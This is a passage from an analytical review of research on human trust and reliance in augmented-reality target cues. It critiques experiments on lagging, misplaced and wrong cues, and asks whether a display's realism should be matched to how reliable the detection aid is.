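The ratings of reliance are less convincing. As a check, Gottsacker and colleagues asked participants how much they had relied on the headset under each procedure. The averages were 3.69 for AR-Only, 3.60 for AR-First, 3.53 for Real-First and 2.83 for Real-Only. They count the check as a success because the averages fall in the expected order. But people who had used only the diamonds gave almost the same rating as people who had looked at the armbands first. Their error rates show that they did behave differently, so the ratings are a poor guide to behaviour. This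 is a reason for caution about questionnaire-based claims that a worse overlay lowers "reliance".

### Diamonds that lag behind

Furuya, Gottsacker and colleagues (2026), in *User Performance and Trust with Network-Connected Augmented Reality Head-Worn Displays*, studied delays and dropouts in separate experiments. Headsets increasingly depend on position data from outside the device, and a round trip through a worldwide cloud service can take more than 1.5 seconds. During a dropout, a mark on the display stops moving.

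For the delay experiment, the researchers replaced the seated figures with ten pairs of walkers, one red and one blue, who paced back and forth over the same three metres. The diamond followed the red walker with an added delay of 0, 0.75 or 1.5 seconds. The walkers moved at 1.5 to 2 metres a second and turned every 1.5 to 2 metres, so at the longest delay the red walker had always turned at least once since being where the diamond now was.

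With that delay, participants who relied only on the diamonds made errors of each kind at a rate approaching 10%. Furuya and colleagues calculate this rate as a share of all 40 walkers in each condition, but only the 20 blue ones could be selected by mistake, so participants selected nearly one in five of those. Under the other three procedures, participants made less than about one error of each kind per condition.

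So glancing at the armband removed most of the harm. People who looked at the armband before the diamond were slower than those who started with the diamond. An aid with a poor overlay can still help someone find the right area quickly, as long as they then look at the target itself.

### What lower trust means here

Delays and dropouts also lowered people's ratings of the system. Because ratings and performance did not change together, Furuya and colleagues conclude that people do not judge well how much harm network faults do.

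Treating these ratings as evidence about appearance has two problems. Participants in the network experiments saw a label on every trial naming the level of delay or dropout, and later rated each level with pictures to remind them. Someone who has just read that the delay is high might give the system a low rating whatever they saw. The larger problem is that the diamond conveys information only through its position. Shifting or delaying it therefore makes the cue less accurate as well as less lifelike, and a sensible user should trust it less.

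Contrast is the most promising of the six factors for separating the effect of a cue's appearance from the effect of its usefulness, because a faint diamond can still be in exactly the right place. If people trusted faint diamonds less while finding targets just as well, appearance alone would be the likely reason. But Bruder and colleagues report that all six factors affected performance, and their abstract has no separate trust results for contrast. Even contrast may change how useful the cue is, because a faint mark is harder to see.

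The finding about calibrated trust also has more than one possible explanation. Good calibration may have helped people perform better, or people who paid closer attention may have both done the task better and judged the system more accurately. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some participants how accurate the diamonds were and seeing whether that improved their performance.

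### Arrows, maps and pictures

The diamonds always corresponded to the right person, even when they were badly placed. Other headset studies have used neatly drawn cues that sometimes mark the wrong thing. Christopher Wickens, who had worked on the Illinois experiments, returned to this problem with a group at Colorado State University.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, analysed data from 56 students who searched a real room containing 48 objects made of toy blocks. Participants studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then looked for it with one of three cues on a HoloLens 2 headset, or with none:

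- An arrow pointed towards the target as the person's head turned, and became a circle once the person was looking at it.
- A minimap showed the room from above, with a box around the target.
- An icon showed what the target looked like, but not where it was.

The cues were always right for half the participants and wrong on two of every twelve trials for the rest. On those trials, a similar object that differed in features such as colour and shape replaced the target, and the arrow and minimap pointed to this lookalike. The correct response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present". Participants knew that the cues might be wrong, but nobody told them when they made a mistake.

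Participants were fastest with the arrow, about ten seconds faster than with no cue. They took two or three seconds longer with the minimap than with the arrow. With the icon, they took about 15 seconds longer than with the arrow and were slower than with no cue. All three cues raised their overall accuracy above the 65% they achieved without a cue.

Warden and colleagues explain the difference in speed with a simple model of search. Let *n* be the number of objects, *T* the time to inspect one, and *a* the time to confirm and report the target. People searching without help find the target, on average, after checking half the objects, whereas the arrow leaves only one to check:

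time without a cue = a + nT/2

time with an arrow = a + T

The arrow therefore saves (n/2 − 1)T. The researchers estimate *T* at about 0.4 seconds, so with 48 objects the arrow saves 23 × 0.4, or roughly nine seconds. In an earlier experiment with 32 objects, reported in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022), Warden, Wickens and colleagues found that perfect cues saved about five seconds, cutting search time from 10.2 to 4.9 seconds. A larger search field can make cues valuable in other designs too. NUILab, the laboratory behind several of these studies, reports that a guiding line saved 7.47 seconds when people searched all around them for several targets.

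Under this model, the earlier argument about clutter and accuracy also applies to speed. A more detailed scene usually contains more possible targets, so *n* is larger and a cue saves more time.

### Why the arrow seemed "too compelling"

When the arrow was right, participants answered correctly 89% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only 13% of the time. With the icon, accuracy fell less, from 80% to 43%. The results for trials that went wrong were:

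| Cue | Correct answers | Average time when answer was wrong | Average time when answer was right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrow | 13% | 11 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Minimap | About 13% | 15 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Icon | 43% | 38 seconds | 52 seconds |

(The paper also says that people with the icon correctly chose the blue block 57% of the time. That is probably their error rate, since 43% fits the overall rate of 23% that the paper gives for all three cues.)

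Warden and colleagues call the arrow "too compelling" because people using it gained the most when it was right and were among the most likely to err when it was wrong. In their view, a cue that seems to sit in the world is so easy to follow that people act on it without examining the object it marks. They connect this to the "lumberjack" principle, which holds that the more an automated aid helps when it works, the more harm it does when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. They also cite Mifsud and colleagues, who found that headset users often failed to notice errors in a directional cue.

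But realism does not explain the results for the minimap. It was a flat plan at a fixed place on the display, with nothing lifelike about it, and people made errors with it about as often as with the arrow. Both cues showed people where to look, and the danger seems to come from marking a location, however the display draws it.

The comparison with the icon has a further problem, because the icon was never wrong. It kept showing the true target while a similar object took the target's place in the room. The 57% of errors with the icon therefore mostly measure how easily people mistook the lookalike for the target, or picked something else, without a cue directing them to the wrong object. Warden and colleagues attributed about half of those errors to people blindly following the automation, but it is hard to see what false cue those people could have followed.

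The icon trials are more useful as a rough baseline. When the target was missing, people using the icon, which gave no directions, answered wrongly 57% of the time, while people sent to the lookalike by the arrow did so 87% of the time. The wrong directions may account for about 30 percentage points of the error rate. That figure could be too high, because people using the icon could compare each object with a picture, while people using the arrow had to remember what they had seen before the search. Testing an arrow beside a small picture of the target would separate the effect of misdirection from the effect of forgetting.

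The response times suggest a more practical reason for following the arrow, which is that it saved time. To answer "not present" with confidence, a person has to reject the lookalike and then search the whole room. In the model, that takes a + nT, about ten seconds longer than an ordinary unaided search. Participants who got these trials right with the arrow took 41 seconds. Participants were told to be fast as well as accurate, and accepting a close match saved a lot of time at a modest risk.

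Some earlier support for the idea of a compelling cue also needs care. Warden and colleagues cite the 2001 realism article by Yeh and Wickens for a comparison between a headset and a handheld display with cues that were 85% reliable. But that article's abstract describes the realism experiment, and the comparison sounds more like the Illinois group's later work. The comparison concerns where the cue appears, so it would not show that a more detailed landscape makes people trust cues too readily.

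### Following the arrow was still a good policy

Participants trusted the wrong arrow nearly every time. By the standard in the first section, this counts as over-reliance only if they could have done better by relying on the arrow less.

Ten arrows in twelve were right, so with the accuracies above, the overall share of correct answers was about

(10 × 89% + 2 × 13%) ÷ 12 = 76%

Someone who followed every arrow would have been right on ten of the twelve trials, or 83%. Participants lost more accuracy through errors on trials with correct arrows than they gained by catching wrong ones. If all errors are equally serious, they relied on the arrow slightly too little. Even the group that knew its cues were always right reached only 92% accuracy with the best cue.

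The judgement changes if acting on a wrong cue is much worse than missing a target. A soldier who might shoot the wrong person should check every arrow, so the students' failure to catch more of the wrong ones is worrying. The experiment shows that people are poor at catching wrong location cues when the marked object looks right, but because the task counted all errors the same, it doesn't show that they weighed the risks badly.

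### Realism that grew along with everything else

In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a Colorado State dissertation, Warden (2024) moved from simple displays towards lifelike ones. Participants searched a still scene on a wide desktop screen in the first experiment, a still scene with a headset in the second, and a moving scene in virtual reality in the third. They looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a rarer, more important one that was never cued.

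Cues helped people in all three experiments, but people also generally followed wrong cues. They were slightly more likely to do so when two cues agreed, one giving the general direction and the other the exact location. There was also a trend towards missing the important uncued target, the tunnelling that the Illinois researchers had found.

The dissertation describes the three settings as increasing in realism, but they are a poor test of the realism hypothesis because the type of display and the size of the search field changed too, and the last scene moved. A headset that shows only part of the scene makes people depend more on a cue to find what is outside its view, however realistic the scene is. If people had followed wrong cues more often in virtual reality than on the desktop, researchers could not have told whether realism or one of the other changes was responsible.

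A later headset experiment suggests that what a wrong cue points at also matters. In *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025), 35 people searched a panorama of natural terrain for objects such as bottles and logs. The cues were perfect in half the trials, but in the other half, one in six pointed to a place with no target while the real target was elsewhere in the scene.

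People made more errors when cues could be wrong, but they did not follow every false cue. Doing so would alone have caused errors on one-twelfth of all trials, or 8.3%. The error rate across both halves was 7.4% with single cues and 5.0% with double cues. Even if false cues caused every error with double cues, people must have recovered from at least 40% of the false cues. Students in the 2023 experiment overcame only 13% of wrong arrows.

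Of the many differences between the two experiments, the type of wrong cue seems especially important. People can easily reject a cue to bare ground, but not one to a close copy of the target. The drone operator from the first section, for example, would probably dismiss a box around empty grass but accept one around a hay bale under netting. How often people follow wrong cues therefore depends partly on which errors the experimenter includes, and misplaced reliance will be more common in a study with convincing lookalikes than in one with empty places.

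### How reliable a cue has to be

The 2023 results suggest roughly how reliable an arrow must be to improve accuracy. If a share *r* of arrows is right, and people respond to right and wrong ones as they did in that experiment, their accuracy is 89r + 13(1 − r) percent. This equals the unaided 65% when *r* is about 0.68. Below that, people would be more accurate but slower without an arrow. They would be more accurate with the icon than with the arrow if the cue were right on fewer than about 77% of trials. These thresholds assume that people would not become more careful as errors grew more common, though they probably would.

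Monfort and colleagues varied the cueing software's reliability from 25% to 100%. They used pictures on an ordinary computer screen, so their results apply to headsets only by analogy. They analysed data from 140 students and online workers, who clicked on every tank they could find in 54 scenes of grassland. The software marked tanks with an icon. Its only errors were misses for one group, where some tanks had no icon, and false alarms for the other, where some houses had an icon.

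There was no single threshold at which the software began to hurt performance. People whose software only missed tanks never did worse than without it, even at 25%. But when the software marked houses, a fairly small share of errors made people miss more tanks than they had unaided. Overall, people whose software marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose software only missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank.

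However, "reliability" meant different things for the two groups. In the group whose software only missed tanks, every icon was on a tank, so cue reliability as defined in the first section was always 100%. Only the group with marked houses saw wrong cues. The comparison therefore shows that leaving targets unmarked does less harm than marking the wrong things, but it doesn't show how people respond to equally reliable cues.

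The groups also had different numbers of tanks to find. Each reliability level had 36 items. At 25% reliability, people in the first group had 36 tanks, nine of them marked, while people in the second group had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. The Illinois experiments showed that observers tend to overlook targets that seldom appear, so the scarcity of tanks may explain some of the extra misses.

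People spent less time on each scene as more houses had icons. The scarcity of tanks could also explain this result, since having fewer to click on would shorten the search even for someone trying just as hard. Monfort and colleagues suggest instead that the false alarms had overwhelmed people and that they gave up. People's readiness to click on houses is better evidence that they had become careless than the shorter times are.

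Distance made these problems worse. People clicked on marked houses and missed tanks more often when the objects were far away. This is some of the clearest evidence in headset and closely related research that people accept wrong cues more readily when they can see less. It supports the checking explanation, since distance does not make a scene less realistic. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if software can't be reliable enough at long range, designers might have it mark only nearby targets and leave people to search for distant ones.

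### When trust follows the wrong thing

Trust ratings in the tank study hardly reflected the difference between the two kinds of error. Both groups lost trust to a similar extent as reliability fell, although false alarms did far more damage. Neither group ever trusted the software more than they trusted themselves. (The abstract adds that distance, too, had less effect on trust than on performance. But people gave their ratings after sets of scenes that mixed near and far targets, so the study could not measure how distance affected trust.)

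With the diamonds, by contrast, trust changed more than performance did, possibly because their fault was easier to see. A diamond floating 17 centimetres to the side of a head is obvious and may suggest bad equipment, even if it rarely causes a mistake. An icon on a house can lead someone to overlook a tank elsewhere without realising they have missed it. People who judge an aid by the faults they notice will trust a tidy but misleading overlay too much, and they will undervalue a useful one whose faults are visible.

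No experiment has yet compared crisp marks with crude ones in the same positions, with the same number of wrong cues, and counted how often people accepted the wrong ones. The diamond experiments varied the quality of the overlay but never marked the wrong person, and the block and tank experiments included wrong cues without varying how well the display drew them.

### Errors from real software

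In most of these studies, the experimenters decided in advance which cues would be wrong. Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, instead examined the imperfect cues that machine learning produces. The title refers to experiments in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Raikwar's dissertation on the same subject, *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024), warns that people who rely heavily on unreliable cues may come to follow automation uncritically.

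Detection software's errors matter because they follow patterns. The software is more likely to mark a hay bale shaped like a truck than a patch of empty grass, and the 2023 experiment imitated this by using lookalikes. But the experiment's wrong cues came at a fixed rate, whereas real software may make more errors when the picture is poor.

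## Whether a display should look only as good as its aid is reliable

In the headset search for blocks and the screen search for tanks, wrong cues looked just like right ones. A designer could help people tell them apart by matching the display's realism to the aid's reliability, using crisp, lifelike imagery for cues that are usually right and cruder imagery for cues that are often wrong. The idea follows from the belief that people trust realistic imagery more, since a designer could then use appearance to show people how much to trust the cues.

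The proposal is that a display's visible quality, such as its sharpness, should rise and fall with the probability that a cue is correct, so that people rely on each cue about as much as they should. This can work only if people rely less on a cue when the display looks worse, and if the system can estimate that probability well enough to set the quality. Lowering the quality also must not make the target harder to judge, because how much people should rely on a cue depends on what they can see for themselves as well as on how likely the cue is to be correct.

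Designers could lower the realism of the whole scene, or make only the doubtful cues faint or fuzzy. They could also show the aid's reliability in numbers or dots instead of signaling it through appearance. Smallman and St. John instead advise designers to simplify the picture and warn users where they are likely to go wrong.

### Degrading the whole scene

Lowering the realism of the whole scene is the most literal version of the proposal and the least promising. Its best support is Yeh and Wickens's report that detailed terrain increased reliance on cues. But if this happened because targets were harder to see in the detailed terrain, as Yeh concluded, then plainer terrain would reduce reliance by making them easier to find. A designer can remove trees from a simulated landscape, but can lower the realism of live video only by blurring, darkening or coarsening the picture. That makes targets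 harder to find, so it should increase people's need for the aid.

Blurring a display to discourage reliance on a poor aid can make relying on that aid the operator's best policy. Suppose an aid is right 60% of the time under trees, and an operator with a clear picture and no aid is right 70% of the time. By the earlier formula for justified reliance, the odds that the aid is right when the two disagree are 1.5 ÷ 2.33, or 0.64, so the operator should usually overrule it. If the designer blurs the picture and the operator's own accuracy drops to 55%, the odds become 1.5 ÷ 1.22, or 1.23. The operator should then follow the aid, and will be right 60% of the time instead of at least 70%.

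People seem to rely more on an aid when the display is worse. Shooters in Kogler's live-fire experiment said they relied more on the aid as their goggles got darker. Noisier pictures had a similar effect in Spain's radar experiment, even though trust in the aid fell slightly. A designer who tested a degraded display with a trust questionnaire might therefore conclude that it had reduced reliance on the aid when it had increased it.

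A defender of this version could reply that designers should remove only decoration, such as shadows and textures that give no information about the target. That seems reasonable for a computer-generated map. It is much harder with video, because the software would have to identify which parts of the picture held no evidence about the target, and software that could do that would already make fewer mistakes. With a see-through headset, the user is looking at the real world, so there is no decoration to remove.

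### Fainter and fuzzier marks

Changing only the cue avoids this problem, because the picture inside the box stays intact. The main evidence that people can read a degraded mark comes from *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002), which used degraded or blended icons to show how certain a system was that a radar contact was hostile or friendly. In the first of two studies, participants could sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each intended to represent different levels of uncertainty.

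The second study used three of those sets. Participants had to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly, using degraded icons with probabilities, ordinary icons with probabilities, or degraded icons alone. They did better on some measures with degraded icons alone than with the other two displays, and equally well on the rest.

Blur can apparently replace a number without doing harm. But all three displays conveyed uncertainty in some form, so the comparison does not show how much degraded icons help compared with no information about uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) describe the result as an improvement, which readers could easily take to mean an improvement over displays that give no such information.

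Ranking icons is also easier than knowing which probability each one represents. Someone could put every icon in the right order and still take a 60% icon to mean 85%. Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) partly addressed this in four experiments, reported in *Displaying Uncertainty*. The first three used simulated stock purchases with uncertain information about profitability. Participants performed about equally well with blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers and combinations of these, but better when the display divided the probabilities into finer steps. In the fourth, participants indicated which probabilities they thought each display could represent. Their answers were very similar across people and formats, and closely related to the intended meanings.

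In these experiments, people used blur as a code, much as they would use a number. The results can be explained without assuming that they found a blurred icon less believable, as they might a crude picture. The evidence therefore supports graded marks but gives designers no particular reason to make those marks look unrealistic, and a colour scale might work just as well. A radar icon also differs from a box on video because there is no image behind it to check. Blurring the icon hid no evidence from Finger and Bisantz's participants, whereas a wide, smeared box outline on video could cover part of a truck.

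Transparency may be a worse way to show uncertainty than fuzziness. Gardony and colleagues cite work by MacEachren's group in which people rated fuzziness the most intuitive of six ways to show uncertainty and transparency the least. They warn that using such effects on a target box could make it harder to see.

That could lead operators to miss targets, because the faintest boxes would often mark the ones they most need help finding. Suppose the software draws 100 boxes under trees, 60 of them on trucks. If operators overlook a quarter of those 60 because the boxes are faint, the cue won't help them find 15 of the trucks. They are also unlikely to find many of those 15 unaided, since the branches that make the software less reliable also hide the trucks from people.

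Designers could keep every outline equally bright and vary something that affects visibility less, such as whether the line is solid or broken. They would still have to make clear what the variation meant. A soldier could take a fuzzy edge to mean that the software is unsure where the truck is, when it is unsure whether the object is a truck. Given the headset experiments with shifted and jittering marks, a soldier might also blame the equipment for the fuzziness.

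A less insistent mark might have an advantage, though, if it left more attention for the rest of the scene. Gardony and colleagues cite Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017), which concerned software for finding abnormalities in medical images, as evidence that showing an algorithm's uncertainty reduces attentional tunnelling. Such software often marks every suspicious spot the same way, so a spot that barely crosses the threshold looks as alarming as one rated as almost certainly abnormal, whereas graded marks show the difference.

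Some software for reading mammograms shows its findings only on request. The reader selects a suspicious place, and if the software has found something there, it displays the finding with a malignancy rating. In a test of this arrangement, detection improved significantly (p = 0.012), and average reading time rose only from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds a case. Showing marks only on request keeps them from drawing a reader's eyes away from something else. But much of what a soldier searching a hillside wants from a cue is to be led to places the soldier would never have looked, and this arrangement can't do that.

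### One aid, two reliabilities

All these versions need a value of *r*, but for most aids no single value is accurate in all conditions. If cues are right 90% of the time in open ground and 60% of the time under trees, and half the cues fall in each, the average is 75%. A display that looks 75% reliable everywhere then understates the reliability of cues in the open by 15 percentage points and overstates it for cues under trees by the same amount.

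Suppose an operator looking inside a box spots a real target 80% of the time, and mistakenly sees one 20% of the time when there is none. If the operator sees nothing, the odds that a target is there fall by a factor of four. In the open, they fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so the operator should still accept the cue. Under trees, they fall from 1.5:1 to 0.375:1, so the operator should reject it. An operator who knows only the aid's average reliability starts from 3:1 in both places, ends at 0.75:1, and will reject both cues, although the one in the open is probably right.

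If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an operator who makes the best use of what the display shows will get these results for 100 cues in each place:

| Reliability shown | Correct in the open | Correct under trees | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% in the open, 60% under trees | 90 | 80 | 85% |
| 75% everywhere | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 90% everywhere | 90 | 60 | 75% |

The display's appearance therefore has to match the reliability of each cue, or at least of the cues in each kind of terrain. The last row shows what can happen when the estimates of reliability are bad. If the software reports as much confidence under trees as in the open, the operator accepts every cue in both places and does worse than if the display used a plain average.

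The example generously assumes that the operator sees equally well in both places. Suppose they make out only 60% of the real targets under trees, still with 20% false sightings. The operator with separate figures would then be right on 68 cues under trees, and 79% overall. The operator with the average would do best to accept every cue under trees, which gives 60 correct there and 70% overall, worse than the 75% from showing 90% everywhere. Separate, accurate figures give the best result in both versions of the example, but whether an average is better than overconfident figures depends on how well the operator can see.

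The software's confidence should vary with the reliability of each cue, as well as being right on average. An aid that gave all 200 cues a confidence of 75% would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but would not help anyone decide which to accept. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust can have good resolution only if the display distinguishes the better cues from the worse ones. The display also needs enough steps. If it called everything above 50% "probable", it would treat the two kinds of terrain alike, even if the software assigned them different confidence levels.

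Confidence estimates are also likely to be least reliable when users need them most. Gardony and colleagues note that current classifiers perform poorly in "open-set" conditions, meaning complex and changing settings that the training data did not fully represent. For example, a classifier trained without images of hay bales under netting may label one a truck with high confidence. A matched display would then draw an especially crisp box around the bale. Because operators have learned over weeks of use that crisp boxes are usually right, matching makes the classifier's confident mistakes more persuasive than they would be on an ordinary display.

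### Numbers, dots and changing confidence

Designers can tell people how reliable the aid is without changing the picture or the cue. The best test of doing this case by case comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence, including how it had changed.

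Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. Both groups had some information about reliability, so the difference seems to come from updating it, as the example of open ground and trees would suggest. The researchers got these results without changing how realistic anything looked.

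The benefit may not carry over fully to target cueing. A pilot who treats the wrong kind of icing can feel the aircraft respond badly and try something else, and some of the improvement may have come from these second attempts. A soldier cannot take back a shot at the wrong person, so confidence information would have to change the first decision. A study of target cueing should therefore measure that decision separately.

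An earlier icing experiment suggests that the kind of information on a display also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with a status display that described the problem, or with a command display that gave instructions for dealing with it. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays. For a target cue, the equivalent choice might be between "possible vehicle" and "engage". If the same pattern holds, replacing a command with a description could protect people from wrong cues more than any change in the sharpness of the box.

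However, people who are told how reliable an aid is do not automatically use that information well. The analysts in Setter and colleagues' study did not use it well for the least reliable cues, and neither did many participants in Spain's study for the lowest confidence ratings.

Better formats may prevent some of these mistakes. Gardony and colleagues recommend frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", because people can count outcomes instead of interpreting a percentage. This especially helps those who are less comfortable with numbers. They also recommend animations that show a series of possible outcomes drawn from the software's estimate. People judge a spread of outcomes better from these animations than from error bars, which even experts often misread.

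Their own display, a bar and dots, combined these ideas but made little difference to soldiers' overall error rate. Ten dots can also show only multiples of 10%, so an estimate of 75% fills eight of them and turns odds of 3 to 1 into 4 to 1. This distortion is small, and the soldiers' haste probably mattered more. An operator watching a drone feed has more time and might benefit more from the same display.

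Some researchers think it is better to explain an aid's limits to soldiers than to try to perfect its software. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Jamieson, who studies automated target detection for soldiers, argues that the technology can be worthwhile even with errors, as long as a human pulls the trigger and understands its pitfalls. He suggests putting effort into explaining what reliability information means. Understanding the pitfalls is hard, because a soldier can know that the aid is right 75% of the time overall without knowing that it is right only 60% of the time under the trees in front of them.

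### Simplifying the picture and warning of errors

As a different remedy for naive realism, Smallman and St. John advise designers in *Naive Realism* to caricature the scene, removing detail that makes objects harder to identify but keeping enough for them to look familiar. A caricature can stay realistic in the features that matter to the task. They say their "symbicons", which combine symbols and realistic icons, were extremely successful for both performance and preference.

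They want to make the picture easier to read, whereas matching a display to its aid's reliability would mean deliberately making it less attractive or less clear when the aid is unreliable. They specifically reject a return to sparse, unattractive displays, and a well-drawn caricature might even look better than the lifelike version. If the caricature succeeds, people will be better at checking cues, which should reduce over-reliance whatever they feel about the aid.

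Their second piece of advice is to show people what they miss, as the list of changes in CHEX did, without distracting them. For target cueing, this could mean reminding the operator which parts of the scene they have not yet looked at. Such a reminder would address the unmarked targets that people missed in the Illinois experiments, which changing the look of the boxes would not reveal. Smallman and St. John give gridlines as an example of help that can get in the way. Gridlines help people judge depth in a perspective view but clutter the back of the scene, where people need them most.

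They also want displays to point out the errors that users are likely to make. Their example of a poor warning is the one on car mirrors that objects are closer than they appear, which doesn't indicate how much closer or what to do about it. When they wrote, they were testing a graphic that showed the likely size of a distance error and let the user move easily to a view where errors were less likely. When a drone's camera moved over woodland, a comparable warning would show the cue's error rate there and offer the operator a thermal image or another angle.

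People soon stop noticing a warning that is always shown. Okamura and Yamada showed people a cue only when their trust seemed to need correcting, and every type of cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue. This approach could suit a system that is usually reliable and fails in recognisable conditions. But the system would have to infer a person's trust from their behaviour, and an operator who accepts ten boxes in a row may trust the system too much or may have checked each target carefully.

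### When trust does not follow reliability

A matched display depends on people revising their trust when the signal changes. Two online experiments show how poorly trust can track reliability when people have to judge that reliability for themselves. In the first, 98 participants judged whether blue or orange covered more of a pattern shown for 1.2 seconds, with a split of only 51 to 49. An aid gave a recommendation before each of 300 trials. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six equal steps of the task in one group and fell from 100% to 50% in the other. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary but received no feedback on their own answers or the aid's.

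Trust fell, after a delay, in the group whose aid was getting worse. It also fell in the group whose aid was improving, even though that aid ended up perfect. Yet this second group became more accurate as the aid did. Some of them must have used its advice well on at least some trials while rating it less trustworthy than before.

The second experiment gave 49 other people an aid that started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even though copying the aid in the last three blocks would have given them 100%. People in the first experiment, by contrast, relied on their aid increasingly well as their trust in it fell.

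Neither experiment tested a matched display, since the aid looked the same throughout. A supporter of matching could fairly say that this was the problem, and that participants with the improving aid needed a sign that it had improved. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, who had such information, did estimate accuracy better. Still, people who begin with a bad aid may stop paying attention to it and so not notice when its marks become sharper. It would be safer to withhold an aid until it is reasonably good than to release it early with a crude display.

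In both experiments, trust followed the aid's reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own ability, perhaps because they felt better able to judge whether the aid was right. This is another reason not to degrade the scene. Blurring it would make people less sure of what they saw, which might weaken the connection between trust and reliability that the blur was meant to strengthen.

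### What developers plan to show

Developers of combat identification software accept that users need to know how certain its results are. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a way to combine evidence about distant objects from several sources. It calls for the software to convey the "uncertainty, ambiguity, and ignorance" in its results to the person making the decision. Evidence may be imprecise, belong to a different object nearby, or conflict with evidence from another sensor. The object may also be of a kind that isn't among the system's possible answers.

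A single scale from crude to crisp cannot show these differences. The transferable belief model is a mathematical theory that allows some belief to remain uncommitted when the evidence does not favour any answer. Suppose that the evidence about one vehicle puts 0.45 of the belief on "friend", 0.45 on "enemy" and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. For another vehicle, the figures are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. To turn belief into a probability for a decision, the model splits the uncommitted part equally, which gives

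0.45 + 0.10/2 = 0.50

0.05 + 0.90/2 = 0.50

A half-full bar or a half-sharp box would look the same for two vehicles even if the sensors had collected plenty of conflicting evidence about the first and almost none about the second. Another look is much more likely to resolve the uncertainty about the second, so an operator deciding where to point the camera next would want to be able to tell the two cases apart.

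*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two ways of showing the uncertainty in target identifications made by aided target recognition. One used labels and the other used dots, with a hover function. The researchers ran both on a version of TAK, a shared map display for military users, with simulated forces supplying the targets. They paused the scenario at decision points to assess users' awareness of the situation. Comparing displays this way is fairly inexpensive because they don't have to be built into equipment first.

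In 2024, Gardony and colleagues, working for the US Army, still described displays of an algorithm's uncertainty as something future soldier systems could include. Hollands told Motherboard that the project on automated target detection would go on to field trials with working detectors on weapons. These accounts concern plans, prototypes and simulations, so they do not establish whether the military headsets and target-recognition software in use in 2025 and 2026 show users how confident the algorithm is, or whether any of them change a cue's appearance to match that confidence.
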